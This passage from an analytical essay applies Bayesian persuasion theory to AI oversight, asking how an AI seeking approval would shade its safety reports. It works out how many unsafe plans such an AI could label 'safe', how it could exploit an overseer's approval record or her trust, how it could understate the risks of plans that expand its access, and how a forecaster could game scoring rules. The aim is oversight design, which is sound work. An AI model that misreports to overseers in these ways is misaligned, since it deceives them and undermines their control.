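| Reveal innocence, pool the two crimes | 5 years | 3 years |

Full disclosure is thus "dominated" in this example, since another rule is never worse and sometimes better. Dworczak and Pavan's sender first discards every rule that falls short of the best guarantee. From the rest, it picks the rule that does best if its own expectations are right. Here, that rule reveals innocence and pools the two crimes.

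Under their separation theorem, such a sender may pool several states, leaving the receiver unsure which is true, only if the sender does at least as well as under full disclosure at every belief the receiver could hold over those states. A single belief at which the sender does worse rules out the pool, because a witness could lead the receiver to it. For example, a judge who is 90% sure that a defendant is innocent acquits him, whereas full disclosure would give a 10% chance of conviction. The prosecutor must therefore separate innocence from both crimes. He may pool the two crimes, because uncertainty between them never shortens the expected sentence.

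When there are only two states, either full disclosure is the only robust rule or the robust rules are the same as the standard ones. In the approval example, full disclosure is the only robust rule, because at a belief of 0.1 the overseer rejects every plan but would approve one in ten under full disclosure.

Dworczak and Pavan claim that for any standard solution, there is a robust solution that is either more informative in Blackwell's sense or impossible to rank against it. This means no standard solution is strictly more informative than a maximally informative robust one, but it doesn't mean robust senders always disclose more than standard ones. The claim fails if the witness has to decide what to reveal without first seeing the prosecutor's message.

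In some problems, a concern for robustness doesn't change which rule the sender uses. Dworczak and Pavan discuss a sender who gives a monopolist information about what a buyer is willing to pay, and who wants to leave the buyer as well off as possible. A monopolist who knows everything leaves the buyer with nothing, so full disclosure is the worst outcome. Every rule therefore gives the buyer the same guarantee, and robustness gives the sender no reason to choose a different one.

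In another of their examples, a buyer purchases a product if its expected quality is at least as high as its price. A robust seller separates every quality that makes the purchase worthwhile from every quality that doesn't, but need not distinguish between products within either group. Similarly, an AI seeking approval for plans with many degrees of safety would tell the overseer which plans to approve, and could leave out how dangerous the others are. That would be enough for this decision, but not for deciding, say, whether to shut the project down. The seller also knows the price, so the AI would need to know how safe a plan must be for the overseer to approve it.

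In a preliminary draft, *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, Kitano and Yanagita (2026) pair each disclosure rule with a set of more informative rules that might replace it, to specify how much might leak. Full disclosure is best if the whole truth might leak whichever rule the sender picks. But they also assume that nothing can leak if the sender gives no information, so silence may be an exception. Silence wouldn't help an AI whose overseer rejects plans by default, but an AI whose overseer approves them by default might well prefer it.

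### When the prior is unknown

In these models, the sender knows the prior and is unsure only about later information. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior and plans for the worst case. The sender knows only that this prior gives each state at least some minimum probability, and a lower minimum means the sender knows less.

With two states, such as safe and unsafe, the AI prepares for the most sceptical overseer it considers possible. If 30% of plans are safe but the AI knows only that the overseer's prior probability of safety is at least 0.15, it reports 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, of the unsafe plans as "safe". It would report about 43% of them as "safe" if it knew the overseer's prior was 0.3.

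When there are many possible states, the sender's ignorance also changes which plans get approved. Suppose each plan has a safety score, and the overseer approves a plan if its expected score is above some threshold. In the standard model, where the sender and overseer share a prior, the sender recommends every plan above a somewhat lower cutoff and none below it, so the overseer approves some mediocre plans but never the worst ones. Kosterina's sender, who doesn't know the overseer's prior, recommends plans across a wider range of scores but with a lower probability, and if it is ignorant enough, it sometimes recommends even the worst plans. In her courtroom version, a judge may sometimes convict completely innocent defendants, which would never happen if the prosecutor knew and shared the judge's prior. This is a drawback in a safety review, where one catastrophic plan could matter more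 than several mediocre ones.

Kosterina's welfare results are more reassuring, because the receiver strictly prefers an ignorant sender to one who knows her prior exactly. Making an already ignorant sender more ignorant sometimes hurts both of them, but it helps the receiver if the sender's rule recommends the high action with some probability in every state. Kosterina suggests that courts might have reason to limit what prosecutors know about which judge will hear their case.

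### Regret and the return of misreporting

If the sender might face someone nothing could persuade, every rule guarantees a payoff of zero, so the worst-case criterion cannot rank the rules. Parakhonyak and Sobolev therefore use regret instead, and in their model the sender can become less truthful as it knows less.

Let λ stand for the overseer's optimism, the largest fraction of unsafe plans that the AI can call "safe" and still persuade her. Let α be the share of plans that are safe, and let μ be the fraction of unsafe plans that the AI actually reports as "safe". Its loss, compared with an AI that knows λ, is:

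- (1 − α)(λ − μ) if μ is at most λ
- α + (1 − α)λ if μ is greater than λ

As in the three-overseer example, the AI loses more by being too bold than by being too cautious. With α at 0.3 and λ at 3/7, it loses 20 percentage points of approval if it chooses μ = 1/7, and all 60 if it chooses μ even slightly above 3/7.

No single value of μ minimizes regret, because an overseer whose optimism is just below that value would reject everything. The AI does better by drawing μ at random. It can get the same result from one fixed rule that uses a scale of grades. Each grade means "approve if your optimism is at least this high". Safe plans receive grades from the whole scale, while unsafe plans receive either one of these grades or "reject". Every overseer gets the same grades and decides how strong a recommendation she needs.

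Parakhonyak and Sobolev prove that an AI that knows α but nothing about λ can keep its regret to at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points of approval. To see why, let v be the approval rate the AI aims for and V the highest rate the overseer would allow. The AI gets v if v is at most V, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the AI draws its target v from between 1/e and 1 with density 1/v, which integrates to 1 over that range and makes lower targets more likely. Every target up to the overseer's limit V succeeds, so the AI's average approval rate is the integral of v × 1/v = 1 from 1/e to V, which is V − 1/e. An AI that knew the overseer would get V, so the regret is 1/e for every overseer whose limit is at least 1/e. For a stricter overseer, the regret is smaller, because even an AI that knew her would get less than 1/e.

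The AI cannot guarantee regret below 1/e when at most 1/e of plans are safe. Suppose overseers vary so that the chance of V being at least v is 1/(ev), for every v between 1/e and 1. If the AI aims for any rate v in this range, it wins v × 1/(ev) = 1/e on average, and a lower target wins less. An AI that could identify each overseer would average 2/e, so the average regret is at least 1/e. If more than 1/e of plans are safe, the AI can keep its regret lower.

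When the AI knows neither α nor λ, the bound rises to about 0.567. The AI's hardest cases are when safe plans are common but the overseer is sceptical, or when safe plans are rare but she is trusting. If the AI knows her outside option and that her prior matches the true share of safe plans, these mismatches can't occur and the bound returns to 1/e.

A little ignorance makes this AI more truthful, but a lot can make it less truthful. In the following table, 30% of plans are safe, and the AI knows only that the overseer's limit V lies in a given range. The other columns show the share of unsafe plans that it reports as "safe" under each criterion. For the regret-minimising AI, which chooses at random, this share is an average.

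| Highest approval rate the overseer might allow | Worst-case AI | Regret-minimising AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60% | 43% | 43% |
| 55% to 65% | 36% | 37% |
| 45% to 75% | 21% | 31% |
| 30% to 90% | 0% | 38% |
| 30% to 100% | 0% | 47% |

The worst-case AI always prepares for the strictest overseer in the range, and discloses fully once the range includes someone who approves only plans that are certain to be safe. The regret-minimising AI also discloses more at first, because it has more to lose from being too bold. But as the range widens, a rule made for the strictest overseer would miss many approvals from the most trusting one, and at some point the AI prefers to risk complete rejection by the strict overseers. In the bottom row, it reports more unsafe plans as "safe" than it would if it knew that the limit was exactly 60%.

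The overseer may still be better off. If the AI knew her limit was 60%, she would make 70 correct decisions in every 100. With the regret-minimising AI from the bottom row, she makes about 76. When that AI is too bold for her, she rejects the plan, as she would have anyway, and when it is more cautious than it needed to be, she learns something useful. In the approval example, no rule can leave her worse off than the one tailored to her, which already gives her nothing of value. So an AI that misreports more isn't necessarily worse for the overseer, provided that she knows its rule.

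### When the AI doesn't know what the overseer wants

The overseer's goals may be harder to guess than her beliefs. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender who shares a prior with the receiver but doesn't know the receiver's utility function. The receiver adopts or rejects an offer, and the sender wants her to adopt it.

If the overseer's utility could be anything, the sender's worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of states grows. Knowing her goals could then have raised the adoption rate from near 0 to near 1. This happens because the sender doesn't know in which states she would want to adopt, so it doesn't know which states it can safely pool.

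But if the sender knows only how the receiver ranks the states, regret is again at most 1/e, however many states there are. An AI that submits plans for a safety review would presumably know that the reviewer prefers safer plans, which is the only ranking it needs. So even if the reviewer keeps her exact threshold secret, or the exact weight she puts on each kind of mistake, the AI keeps much of its power to steer her decision.

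The 1/e bound limits the difference in approval rates, so the proportional loss can still be large. If an AI that knew the overseer could win approval only 5% of the time, an ignorant AI that never wins approval has a regret of only 5 percentage points, even though its proportional loss is 100%. Babichenko and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee the sender a fixed positive share of the payoff it would get with full knowledge, even if it knows the receiver's ranking.

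An AI that is only slightly unsure of the overseer's preferences usually does almost as well as one that knows them. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky prove this in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) for worst-case and regret-minimising senders in models with finitely many states and actions. In the approval example, suppose the overseer's threshold is between 0.49 and 0.51. An AI that aims for 0.51 wins approval for 58.8% of plans, compared with 60% if it knew the threshold was 0.5.

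The result is "generic", meaning it holds unless the payoffs are finely balanced. Gradwohl and colleagues give an example of such a balance. A job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. She values a long-term contract at 1, a short-term contract at 0.1 and rejection at 0, and she influences the recruiter by suggesting whom to ask for references. If he knew she was qualified, he would be almost indifferent between the two contracts.

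If he is exactly indifferent and breaks ties in her favour, full disclosure gets her the long-term contract half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If he likes the long-term contract very slightly less, he never offers it, and no disclosure rule gets her more than 0.1. A tiny change in his preferences therefore lowers her expected payoff by at least 0.4.

The same example shows that a worst-case sender doesn't always favour full disclosure. If the candidate fears that the long-term contract is out of reach, she aims for the short-term one, which the recruiter will offer when he is 75% sure that she is qualified. By mixing some unqualified cases in with the qualified ones, she can bring him to that belief two-thirds of the time. This guarantees her a payoff of about 0.067, compared with 0.05 under full disclosure. A regret-minimising candidate would reject the mixing rule, because she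 would miss out on more than 0.4 if the long-term contract turned out to be available.

Unlike the prosecutor, who worries that someone else will inform the judge, the candidate worries only about what the recruiter wants. No witness can break up the candidate's pool, so she has no reason to break it up herself. In Hu and Weng's model and in Dworczak and Pavan's, fear of another source pushes the sender towards disclosure. An organisation that relied on those results would help its overseer more by giving her independent tests that the AI can't foresee than by hiding her preferences.

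### What a record of decisions gives away

An AI may not stay ignorant of its overseer, because her past decisions reveal something about her beliefs. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, a prosecutor doesn't know how many defendants are guilty but does know that the court convicts 40% of them. The judge knows the true rate, and the prosecutor knows that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

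From this statistic, he can infer that the overall rate of guilt is between 20% and 70%. It is 20% if earlier prosecutors sought as many convictions as they could, because only half of the convicted defendants were then guilty. It is 70% if they sought as many acquittals as they could, because all the convicted defendants were then guilty, and so were half of the 60% whom the court acquitted.

A worst-case prosecutor prepares for the lower figure. He recommends convicting every guilty defendant and 25% of the innocent ones. He matches the court's existing conviction rate if 20% of defendants are guilty, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and exceeds it if more are guilty.

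An AI could use an overseer's approval record in the same way. Suppose she has approved 40% of past plans and the true share of safe plans, which the AI doesn't know, is 30%. The AI would win approval for 47.5% of plans by reporting all the safe plans and a quarter of the unsafe ones as "safe". It would win approval for 30% with full disclosure and 60% if it knew her prior exactly. So the AI can use a single number from her record to get more than half of the extra approvals it could gain by knowing her prior, without asking her what she believes.

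The record is less useful when there are more than two states. Many priors can then explain the same decisions, and each requires a different rule, so the sender can't be sure of doing as well as the unknown rules that produced the record. The sender can still gain from learning how common the states are. With two possible actions, knowing the probability of each state in which the receiver would want to refuse is enough.

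The prosecutor chose his rule after seeing how the court behaves. Early commitment preserves the AI's ignorance only if the AI chooses its rule before it sees the overseer's record, as well as before it meets her. Using one rule for a long time isn't enough if someone keeps adjusting it to past approvals. Babichenko and colleagues describe related work in which a sender learns from one receiver after another and is compared with the best single rule it could have used throughout.

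### From a worst-case sender to a trained AI

All of these results are theorems about idealised senders. The case for full disclosure requires a sender that cares a great deal about the worst possible outcome, and an AI trained to maximise its average reward has no obvious reason to.

Dworczak and Pavan show that, under fairly mild conditions, a sender that maximises a weighted average of its worst-case and expected payoffs picks the same rules as one that gives the worst case absolute priority, as long as the worst case has enough weight. In the approval example, "enough" means more than half, because each extra unsafe plan reported as "safe" can gain the AI one approval or lose it one. The AI discloses everything if the damaging source gets more than half of the weight. With less than half, it goes back to reporting three in seven unsafe plans as "safe", as it would if the source didn't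 exist.

These weights could also be ordinary probabilities. An AI that cared only about its average approval rate would disclose everything if it expected the most damaging source to turn up in more than half of its reviews. It would have little reason to change its rule for a source that turned up in one review out of 20, because getting twice as many approvals in the other 19 would more than make up for losing nearly all of them in that one.

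The theorems also assume that the overseer knows the AI's disclosure rule and updates her beliefs correctly. The AI is cautious only because it expects her to take into account how often unsafe plans get the label "safe".

People who work with a trained model don't know these probabilities and would have to estimate them from experience. Suppose an overseer approves a plan only if she is at least 3/4 sure it is safe, and she thinks the AI reports one in seven unsafe plans as "safe" when the true figure is three in seven. She expects a quarter of the plans labelled "safe" to be unsafe, so she approves them all, but half of them are unsafe. If the AI could count on an overseer to take its labels at face value, it could get every plan approved by labelling them all "safe", without knowing her prior, her threshold or anything else about her.

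## What changes if the AI does not know its own stakes?

The AI in the approval example always wants approval. Suppose instead that it must choose its disclosure rule before it learns whether it will gain from approval or from rejection. Its reasons for misreporting in one direction might then cancel out its reasons for misreporting in the other. To separate this effect from uncertainty about the overseer, assume the AI knows her beliefs and how she decides. She initially believes a plan has a 0.3 probability of being safe, and she approves it if that probability rises to at least 0.5.

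### Only the average stake matters

The calculation that follows extends the approval example and is not a published result. Let p now stand for the probability that the AI will turn out to want approval, in which case it scores 1 for every plan the overseer approves. Otherwise it wants rejection and scores 1 for every plan she rejects. If she approves a share A of all plans, the AI's expected score per plan is

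pA + (1 − p)(1 − A) = (2p − 1)A + (1 − p).

The disclosure rule affects only A, so the AI's interest in steering her comes down to the number 2p − 1.

At p = 1/2 this number is 0, and the AI scores 1/2 on average whatever it reports. Every rule is therefore equally good for it, and it has no reason to prefer either honest reporting or shading, which here means calling some unsafe plans "safe".

At p = 0.6 the number is 0.2, and the AI does best by maximizing the approval rate, as it would at p = 1. It reports 3/7 of unsafe plans as "safe", and the overseer again makes 70 correct decisions in 100. The AI gains only 0.06 points per plan over full disclosure, compared with 0.3 at p = 1, but it misreports the same share of unsafe plans. Below p = 1/2 the number is negative, so the AI expects to want rejection. It then tells the overseer nothing useful, because she rejects every plan if she learns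 nothing.

The size of 2p − 1 starts to matter once the AI also cares about accuracy. Suppose it gains an extra w whenever the overseer decides correctly. For each additional unsafe plan it reports as "safe", the AI then gains 2p − 1 on average because she approves the plan, but loses w because her approval is a mistake. Shading therefore benefits the AI only if w is below 2p − 1.

| Chance that the AI will want approval | Best rule with no accuracy reward | Accuracy reward needed for full disclosure |
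|---|---|---|
| 100% | Report 3/7 of unsafe plans as "safe" | 1 |
| 60% | Report 3/7 of unsafe plans as "safe" | 0.2 |
| 50% | Any rule | Anything above 0 |
| 40% | Tell her nothing useful | 0.2 |
| 0% | Tell her nothing useful | 1 |

At exactly the reward shown, the AI is indifferent, so in practice the reward should be slightly higher. An AI that doesn't know its stakes therefore still needs a reward to be honest, but the reward can be much smaller than if it knew them.

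If the stakes differ in size, the AI's reports depend on the average stake, not on how often the stakes favour approval or rejection. An AI that slightly prefers rejection in 90% of cases, by 0.1, and strongly prefers approval in the other 10%, by 2, has an average stake of 0.11 in favour of approval. It therefore shades its reports towards approval, even though it usually prefers rejection.

The stakes also have to balance among safe plans and among unsafe plans separately. Suppose 70 of every 100 plans are unsafe, and the AI gains 3 points whenever the overseer approves an unsafe plan and loses 7 whenever she approves a safe one. The stakes balance over all 100 plans, since 70 × 3 − 30 × 7 = 0. But under full disclosure she approves only the safe plans, so the AI loses 210 points. It loses 120 under the 3/7 rule and nothing under silence, so it stays silent.

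All of this requires a rule that ignores the stakes even after the AI discovers them. Otherwise, at p = 1/2, the AI could write a rule that calls 3/7 of unsafe plans "safe" when it wants approval and calls every plan "unsafe" when it wants rejection. It would get its way on 60% of plans in the first case and 100% in the second, an average of 80% instead of 50%. Even without knowing which case she was in, the overseer would approve plans labelled "safe", because half of them would be safe, and reject those labelled "unsafe", because only about 21% of them would be. She would make 70 correct decisions in 100, the same as with no messages.

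### Stakes that are the same in every case

An AI may know a lot about its stakes without knowing anything about the particular case. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* summarises theoretical work according to which self-preservation and power-seeking are near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimisation, because they help with almost any objective. If that is right, an AI can predict that, whatever task it gets, it will want to stay in operation and keep its permissions.

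Early commitment removes only the part of the AI's stakes that varies from case to case. In the approval example, suppose the AI has a stake of 1 that is equally likely to favour approval or rejection, and also gains 0.1 from every approval because approved projects keep it running. The stakes of 1 cancel out on average, but the 0.1 remains, and with no accuracy reward it is enough to make the AI use the 3/7 rule. An accuracy reward just above 0.1 would prevent this. If the AI knew that its stake of 1 favoured approval, the reward would have to be above 1.1.

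One reply is that a goal can be useful for almost everything and still matter very little to a particular decision. Whether an overseer approves a new report layout has almost no bearing on whether the AI keeps running, so a modest reward for accuracy would outweigh that effect. This reply is plausible for routine plans, but it is much less reassuring for plans that widen the AI's access, weaken its monitoring or postpone its replacement, where the shared stake is largest and the overseer most needs an honest answer.

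Another reply is that approval doesn't always help the AI survive. An AI that wants to keep its permissions would want the overseer to approve plans that extend them and reject plans that restrict them, and over many plans these incentives might balance. But a fixed rule may depend on facts about the plan, including whether it extends the AI's permissions. Before seeing any plans, the AI could write the rule "Understate the risks of any plan that gives the system more access", which doesn't mention its stakes. A ban on consulting the stakes would not catch this rule, so someone would have to inspect it for facts that stand in for them.

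The argument also applies only to systems that pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* attributes such systems to current training methods. Pretraining on human text may lead a model to imitate human drives, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them. A system with no preferences about what happens in the world would have no reason to stay in operation. So the argument doesn't establish that every AI has shared stakes, and how far trained models respond to incentives is an empirical question. But it does mean that hiding the details of a case from a goal-directed AI is not enough to balance its interests.

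### Choosing a rule after learning something

The order of events in the proposal can also fail in a simpler way, if whoever chooses the rule already has private information. *Informed Information Design* (Koessler and Skreta, 2022) studies a designer who knows the state before choosing a disclosure rule. The designer can pick any rule, which then operates on the true state. The receiver sees which rule the designer picked and may learn something about the state from that choice. For example, if a company offers customers a product test that is unlikely to find faults, they may suspect that the product has some.

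If the receiver has only two options and the designer always wants the same one, the designer's private information makes no difference. The rule a prosecutor would choose without knowing whether the defendant is guilty already guarantees the conviction of a guilty defendant, so a prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty gains nothing by switching. Likewise, an AI that knows its plan is safe can keep the 3/7 rule, because the overseer approves every safe plan under it. Koessler and Skreta prove that, in a broad class of problems with two actions, the rule that was best before the designer had this information still stands afterwards.

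A third option can change this. In one of their examples, the judge acquits if her belief in guilt is below 1/3, imposes two decades in prison if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and imposes three decades if it is 2/3 or higher. Suppose 10 of every 60 defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor doesn't know which defendants are guilty when he chooses a rule, he would choose one that groups the 10 guilty defendants with 20 innocent ones, so that all 30 get two decades. But a prosecutor who knows his defendant is guilty would rather prove it and secure a sentence of three decades.

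For the informed prosecutor, Koessler and Skreta select a rule that groups the 10 guilty defendants with only 5 innocent ones, and all 15 get three decades in prison. The average sentence over all 60 defendants falls from 1 decade to 0.75, and the number of innocent people in prison falls from 20 to 5. The new rule is more informative in Blackwell's sense, so no judge could be worse off with it.

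This prediction assumes that the judge draws sensible conclusions from an unexpected rule. If she could respond to any unexpected rule by concluding that the defendant is innocent, almost any outcome could persist, including one in which the prosecutor never wins. Koessler and Skreta therefore look for rules that no informed designer could credibly abandon. Switching to another rule is credible only if the receiver attributes the switch to designers who would gain from it.

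The difference can be extreme when there are many possible actions. In their version of the lobbyist example, a politician chooses from a scale of actions, and a lobbyist always wants a higher one but gains less from each further step. As the scale becomes finer, the rule the lobbyist would choose before he is informed approaches no disclosure, while the rule he would choose afterwards approaches full disclosure. A lobbyist with good news wants to prove it, and once he can, the politician assumes that any lobbyist who offers no proof has worse news.

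An overseer who can reject a plan, allow a limited trial or approve it outright is in much the same position as the judge with three options. She may learn less from an AI that commits to its disclosure rule early, because the AI can group safe plans with unsafe ones before it knows which kind it has. If it instead chooses its rule after seeing the plan, an AI with a safe plan has a reason to prove that the plan is safe.

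But waiting can also reduce disclosure. In another of Koessler and Skreta's examples, the receiver wants to match her action to one of two states, and the designer wants her to get it wrong. A mistake is worth 3 to the designer in the first state, which has a probability of 3/4, and 1 in the second. In ignorance, the designer's best rule reveals the first state half the time and otherwise leaves the receiver at even odds. A designer who knows the state can abandon this rule and say nothing. Whichever action the receiver would take in response to silence, the designer gains from the switch in at least one of the two states, so the original rule can't last. The remaining outcome is silence. (The receiver is right 75% of the time either way, so she loses information but not accuracy.)

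When this designer learns the state, it also learns which action it wants. The example therefore shows why a rule chosen before the AI knows its stakes has to stay binding afterward, when the AI might have good reason to change it.

In *Informed communication equilibrium*, Koessler and Skreta (2026) find a similar conflict when the disclosure device cannot observe the state and must rely on the informed party's reports. They prove that an outcome survives the informed party's choice of device if everyone is willing to report truthfully and follow the device's recommendations, and if the informed party gets at least as much as it would get from silence, under some belief about what it knows.

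In the example with three technology adopters, the best device chosen before the informed party has its information gives it an average payoff of 0.75. Once it has the information, only an average of 0.25 is sustainable, the same as with no device. This problem doesn't arise with a single uninformed receiver if the informed party's payoff depends only on the receiver's action. That exception would cover an AI that always wants one overseer's approval, but not an AI whose wishes depend on what it learns.

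The overseer's knowledge of the stakes also matters. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) considers a seller who holds evidence about a product and may profit or lose from a sale. Suppose the seller cannot commit to a disclosure rule. If the buyer knows whether the seller would profit, full disclosure is the only equilibrium. If the buyer doesn't know, every equilibrium involves only partial disclosure. A buyer who knows that the seller wants a sale can treat missing evidence as bad news, but missing evidence is ambiguous if the seller might want to prevent the sale. So anyone who hides the AI's stakes from the AI should avoid also hiding them from the overseer.

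### When a self-interested AI prefers full disclosure

Some interests give the AI no reason to hide anything, even if it knows exactly what those interests are. In *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure* (2023; *RAND Journal of Economics*, summer 2026), Catonini and Stepanov give a condition for this, which they describe as a minimal alignment of interests. The condition applies when the receiver chooses from a continuous range, such as how much computing time to grant, and adjusts her choice smoothly as her beliefs change.

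Write U for the receiver's payoff and V for the sender's, both of which depend on the state and on her action a. The condition concerns the ratio

V′ / (−U″),

where V′ is the sender's gain from a slightly higher action and −U″ measures how sharply the receiver's own marginal benefit falls as the action rises. Dividing by −U″ adjusts for how far she will move once she learns the state, since she moves further if her marginal benefit falls slowly. Full disclosure is best for the sender if this ratio is at least as large whenever she would want to raise her action as it is at any lower action that she would want to reduce. Put loosely, the sender has to value an increase at least as much when it would help her as when it would hurt her.

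The two sides can still disagree in every state. Suppose the right amount of computing time is either 10 or 20 hours, with equal probability, and the AI always wants 4 hours more than the right amount. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the hours granted and the hours it wants. Under full disclosure, the overseer grants 10 or 20 hours, and the AI is always 4 hours short, for a loss of 16. If the AI hides the state, she grants 15. The AI wanted either 14 or 24, so its average loss is (1 + 81)/2 = 41.

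The extra 25 is the variance of the right amount, and it is the same for any fixed bias. So this AI would disclose everything whether its bias was 4 hours or 40, and whether or not it knew the bias when it chose its rule.

Catonini and Stepanov also show when full disclosure fails. If the inequality is reversed throughout for some pair of states, the sender gains by grouping those two states at least partly together. In one of their examples, an employer knows how productive a worker's effort will be. Full disclosure suits a risk-neutral employer if the worker is only moderately risk-averse. But a very risk-averse worker works less when he learns that his effort will be more productive, because he can reach a comfortable income with less effort, and this is when the employer benefits most from his effort.

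The approval example lies outside this theory because the overseer's decision jumps from rejection to approval instead of changing smoothly. *Persuasion and Matching* (2023) describes a test that checks, for two states at a time, whether the sender would rather reveal them or leave the receiver unsure between them. An AI that wants approval fails this test, because the overseer approves both plans if a safe one and an unsafe one carry the same label, but only one if the AI separates them. An organisation could therefore reduce the temptation to shade by giving its overseers graded decisions where it can, although the AI's interests would still have to meet the condition. An AI that only wanted as many hours as possible would gain nothing from disclosure in this example, since the overseer grants 15 hours on average either way.

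### Removing the stakes

A designer could try to build an AI that has no stakes, instead of hiding its stakes from it. In the approval calculation, 2p − 1 would then equal 0 in every case, and any reward for accuracy would lead the AI to choose full disclosure. But a reward for accuracy can itself give the AI a stake, because its predictions may affect what happens.

Forecasters are often paid by a scoring rule, which compares the forecast with the outcome. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. The standard proof that a rule is proper assumes the forecast can't influence the event.

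Suppose an AI thinks a plan has a 15% chance of causing harm if it goes ahead, and the overseer blocks any plan with a forecast of 20% or more. If the AI forecasts 15%, she approves the plan, and the AI's expected penalty is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. If it forecasts 20%, she blocks the plan, no harm occurs, and the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. An AI that cared only about its accuracy score would exaggerate the risk to get the plan blocked.

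*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a general problem. Forecasts that maximise the expected score usually don't match the forecaster's beliefs, and in the paper's simulations the error was often larger than 5–10%. A suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes if there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, but no scoring rule can do this when there are more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

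It might seem better to ask what would happen under each decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast. In a simplified version, predicting many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while predicting few cases leads to no action, and cases rise. Either prediction turns out wrong, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be right, because the forecast affects cases only through the decision about distancing.

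Conditional forecasts restore a correct answer but don't guarantee that the forecaster will give it. In the plan example, the AI could forecast a 20% chance of harm if the overseer approves the plan and 0% if she blocks it. She blocks it, no harm occurs, and the AI gets a perfect score because its false 20% forecast is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules fail in general even for conditional forecasts. One of their remedies ties the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's payoff and adds a suitably scaled proper score. The other scores the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the distribution of outcomes that the forecast brings about.

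*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two earlier remedies. A decision-maker can get honest conditional forecasts if she chooses at random and gives every available action some chance of being taken. In a safety review, she would sometimes have to approve plans that looked dangerous. Alternatively, she can let the expert choose the action and pay it in proportion to the resulting benefit, which someone would have to measure. The paper itself proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. If one forecaster's gain is another's loss, neither benefits from steering the decision towards an outcome that is easier for both to predict.

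*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes consequence-invariant training to avoid this problem. Its system, Scientist AI, learns from a fixed set of data that distinguishes facts from records of what people said, so "this plan is safe" in a memo is treated as a claim somebody made. The system is meant to estimate the probability that the claim is true instead of imitating the person who made it.

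In the plan example, the system would learn from plans whose results were already known, and exaggerating the risk of a new plan couldn't improve its score. It could still predict the effects of its own reports. The restriction also applies to the developers, who may not choose between versions of the system based on how well things turned out after deployment. They may use those results only as data for a later training run.

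The paper's safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training starts. The other is the most that training can increase that share. The paper argues that both are small, because serious harm would need many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them, but it doesn't measure either. The system is also still a proposal, since the paper specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

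The theorem covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones, but in the approval example, an overseer who relies on a single report may approve a dangerous plan after one moderate mistake. The theorem also applies only to the predictor. An AI that drafts plans and tries to carry them out is an agent, and the paper leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor for separate study. A stake-free system could therefore report on the plan to the overseer, but a different system would have to write the plan, and the reporting system would need access to whatever the planning system knew.

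## Does training before deployment fix the rule?

Developers usually finish training a language model and freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before releasing it. This is a kind of early commitment, because it settles how the model will respond before the model meets any particular overseer. But it doesn't produce a fixed rule, because training settles how the model responds to a whole conversation, including the overseer's part in it.

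### A frozen function that reads the conversation

A model with frozen weights is a function that takes in text and assigns a probability π(m | x, c) to each possible reply m, where x is what the model knows about the state, such as the test results for a plan, and c is the rest of its input, including everything the overseer has written. Under a fixed rule, this probability would be the same in any two conversations that differed only in what they revealed about the overseer's beliefs or the model's stakes. Freezing the weights keeps the function the same, but its output can still vary with c.

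Suppose the lenient overseer from the earlier example tells the model that she will accept any plan that is more likely safe than not, and the strict one says she must be three-quarters sure that a plan is safe. A frozen model could then report three in seven unsafe plans as "safe" to the lenient overseer and one in seven to the strict one. In effect, its weights would contain a different reporting rule for each overseer. Even if an overseer doesn't state her threshold, the model may be able to infer it from her job title or the doubts she raises.

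The weights also don't stay frozen for long. Developers collect users' reactions, train the model further and release a new version, so they choose each new rule after learning how overseers responded to the old one. Suppose the first version reports three in seven unsafe plans as "safe" to everyone, and strict overseers reject all its plans. If training rewards approval, the next version can lower that share to one in seven, much as an AI could tune its rule to an overseer's past decisions. Real feedback seems to favour agreement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites earlier findings that people, and the models that stand in for human raters during training, give higher ratings to responses that affirm the user.

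Leaving out human feedback wouldn't be enough to get a fixed rule. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) builds on an earlier finding about attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. The heads that carry a hint from the prompt to the answer already exist after pretraining, before any feedback. Later training changes when and how strongly the model uses them.

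### Changing only the user's stated view

This definition of a fixed rule suggests testing a model by asking it the same question twice and including the user's opinion in only one version. Researchers call the model sycophantic if its answer moves towards that opinion when the user gives no reasons for it.

Shapira and colleagues ran this test on four models from 2026, using multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. (On half of the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the user suggested the right one, so not every switch was a mistake.)

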